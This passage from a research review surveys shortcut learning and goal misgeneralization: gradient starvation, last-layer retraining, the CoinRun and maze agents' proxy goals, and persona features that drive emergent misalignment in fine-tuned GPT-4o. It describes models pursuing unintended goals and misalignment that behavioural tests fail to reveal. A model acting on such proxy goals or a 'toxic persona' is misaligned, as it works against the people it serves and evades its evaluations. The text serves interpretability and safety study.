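They also tested a remedy that penalizes large output scores so that the network never becomes confident enough to stop learning. On Colored MNIST with the color reversed, it raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on gray digits. The network still learned color, and it did as badly as an ordinary network on colored images without digits. But it also learned shape, which usually outweighed color. The researchers used test data to choose the settings, which probably inflates the gain.

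Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a thought experiment in which a network learns from a chess book where red arrows mark the best moves. The network can fit every example by following the arrows, so training doesn't require it to learn chess. Gradient starvation, which leads a network to ignore weaker features, can also help by protecting the network from overfitting if the strongest feature remains reliable.

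A CoinRun agent is in a similar position. If it already gets the coin in every training level by moving right, it has little to gain from learning what a coin looks like. The theorem covers classifiers, so it applies to agents only by analogy. The best support comes from Brown and Young, whose agents learned to value a new feature less when they already valued another feature of the same goal object. They describe this as consistent with gradient starvation, but their evidence comes from the agents' choices, not network internals.

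### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network using a shortcut often still represents the right feature, although gradient starvation might suggest that it doesn't. They took classifiers with ordinary training and replaced only the last layer, which combines the network's features into an answer. They trained the new layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut didn't predict the label.

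On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the shortcut was gender, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The repair also lowered average accuracy by about 4 points on both datasets. The rest of the network hadn't changed, so it must already have represented enough about birds and hair to make these gains possible.

The researchers also trained a network on bird images in which the background always matched the kind of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the background with plain gray. Its earlier training on ImageNet may have helped, since it could have learned useful features before it was trained on the bird images.

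Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit on top and a second picture below. When the lower picture was a harder one, a car or truck, the networks represented it well if the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, but much less well if the digit always matched. When the lower picture was easier, such as another digit, they represented it well even if the top digit always matched the label.

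This is compatible with gradient starvation, because z₂* measures how strongly the output responds to a feature, and a network can represent a feature internally while its output barely responds to it. In the hardest case, where the shortcut is perfect and very simple, the shortcut may also prevent the network from representing the right feature well.

Retraining only the last layer helped less with corrupted images. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on ordinary photographs and photographs rendered in painting styles. Accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted images, rose from 39.8% to 40.7%, whereas training the whole network on the same photographs gave 45.7%. On artistic renditions of objects, retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 23.8% to 27.2%, close to the 27.6% from full training. So robustness to corruption seems to depend more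 on earlier layers.

Retraining the last layer doesn't always stop a classifier from relying on shortcuts. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data and found that the retrained classifiers remained susceptible to shortcuts.

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much different layers contribute to the accuracy lost when a network learns a shortcut. They trained pairs of networks that shared some layers. The remaining layers were trained on data with the shortcut in one network and without it in the other. No single block of layers accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. Early layers contributed mostly by representing the shortcut, and later layers by losing information about the right feature. Retraining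 the last layer can still restore accuracy if enough of that information survives.

### The CoinRun agent's actor and critic

Langosco and colleagues looked more closely at the CoinRun agent, which has two parts. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward the agent will go on to collect. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training.

The researchers tested what the critic's value estimates depended on by giving it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also measured which pixels most affected the estimates, and found that the wall at the end of the level had at least as much effect as the coin.

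They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest value estimate just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. An actor that shared the critic's proxy would have stopped there or come back, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times. Apparently the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

The wall test changed the level and the coin test changed the image, but neither edited the network's internal activity. They are therefore good evidence about what affects the outputs, but only indirect evidence about the mechanism. A degraded signal or a general problem with unfamiliar input is unlikely, because the agent got through the levels competently. The agent's two parts also learned different proxies from the same reward, so a developer can't predict which proxy to expect from a general preference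 for easy features. Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to different inductive biases.

These tests don't establish that the agent perceived the coin and pursued something else. Trinh and colleagues inferred from their experiments on asking for help that a similar agent's internal representation omitted the coin. If so, the CoinRun result fits gradient starvation better than it fits pursuing the wrong target despite perceiving the coin.

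### A maze agent that detects the cheese

The maze agent provides better evidence of intact perception. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' agents that was trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five region in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner.

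The agent's choices depended on the maze. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two routes, predictions of whether it would reach the cheese were right 82.4% of the time when based on three measures of distance, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was nearby, even after the researchers accounted for path length, but all of this evidence is correlational.

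About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the location of the cheese.

Mini and colleagues tested whether the agent used these channels by replacing the channels' values with values from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the agent mainly through the location of the cheese.

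In another intervention, the researchers set one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, in a single channel, to a high value. The agent often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The agent was harder to redirect to places far from its usual path to the corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

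This agent resembles the bird classifiers, since it represents the right feature but often acts on something else. A natural next experiment would be to retrain only the agent's last layer on mazes with the cheese in random places. If the agent then reliably went to the cheese, that would suggest that reweighting existing features can correct both misgeneralized goals and shortcuts. Even then, the two failures could have arisen for different reasons during training.

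Mini and colleagues also describe the agent as having several goals that depend on the situation, so it could look much better in a test with the cheese nearby than in one with the cheese far away.

Evidence about internal goals is mostly less direct for language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained simple classifiers called probes to read an agent's position, goal location and planned moves from its internal activity. A probe's success is correlational evidence that the information is present, but doesn't establish that the agent uses it.

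### Persona features behind emergent misalignment

Researchers have also intervened on language models to study emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into a few active features, here from a set of 2.1 million.

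The researchers picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, tested each by adding it to the original model's activity, and found ten that strongly affected misalignment. The most powerful, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. These interventions are good evidence that the feature helps cause the behavior.

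Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many kinds of characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the features for bad characters because those features make the bad advice more likely, and the model then takes on those characters' other behavior too. Like a classifier that learns a shortcut, the model fits its training data with a feature that is easy to use but also changes its behavior in other situations.

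Two later studies support the idea that these features existed before fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used similar interventions on four open models. Adding a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned, and suitable interventions returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text related to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning and compared their effects with those of random directions. This makes it less likely that the features only describe a change after it has happened.

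Internal features can also reveal a problem that a behavioral test misses. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Its activity also perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models in their main comparison. Both findings are correlational, and the researchers already knew what kind of misbehavior to look for. They had also compared models before and after brief fine-tuning, which is much easier than finding an unknown problem after long, varied training.
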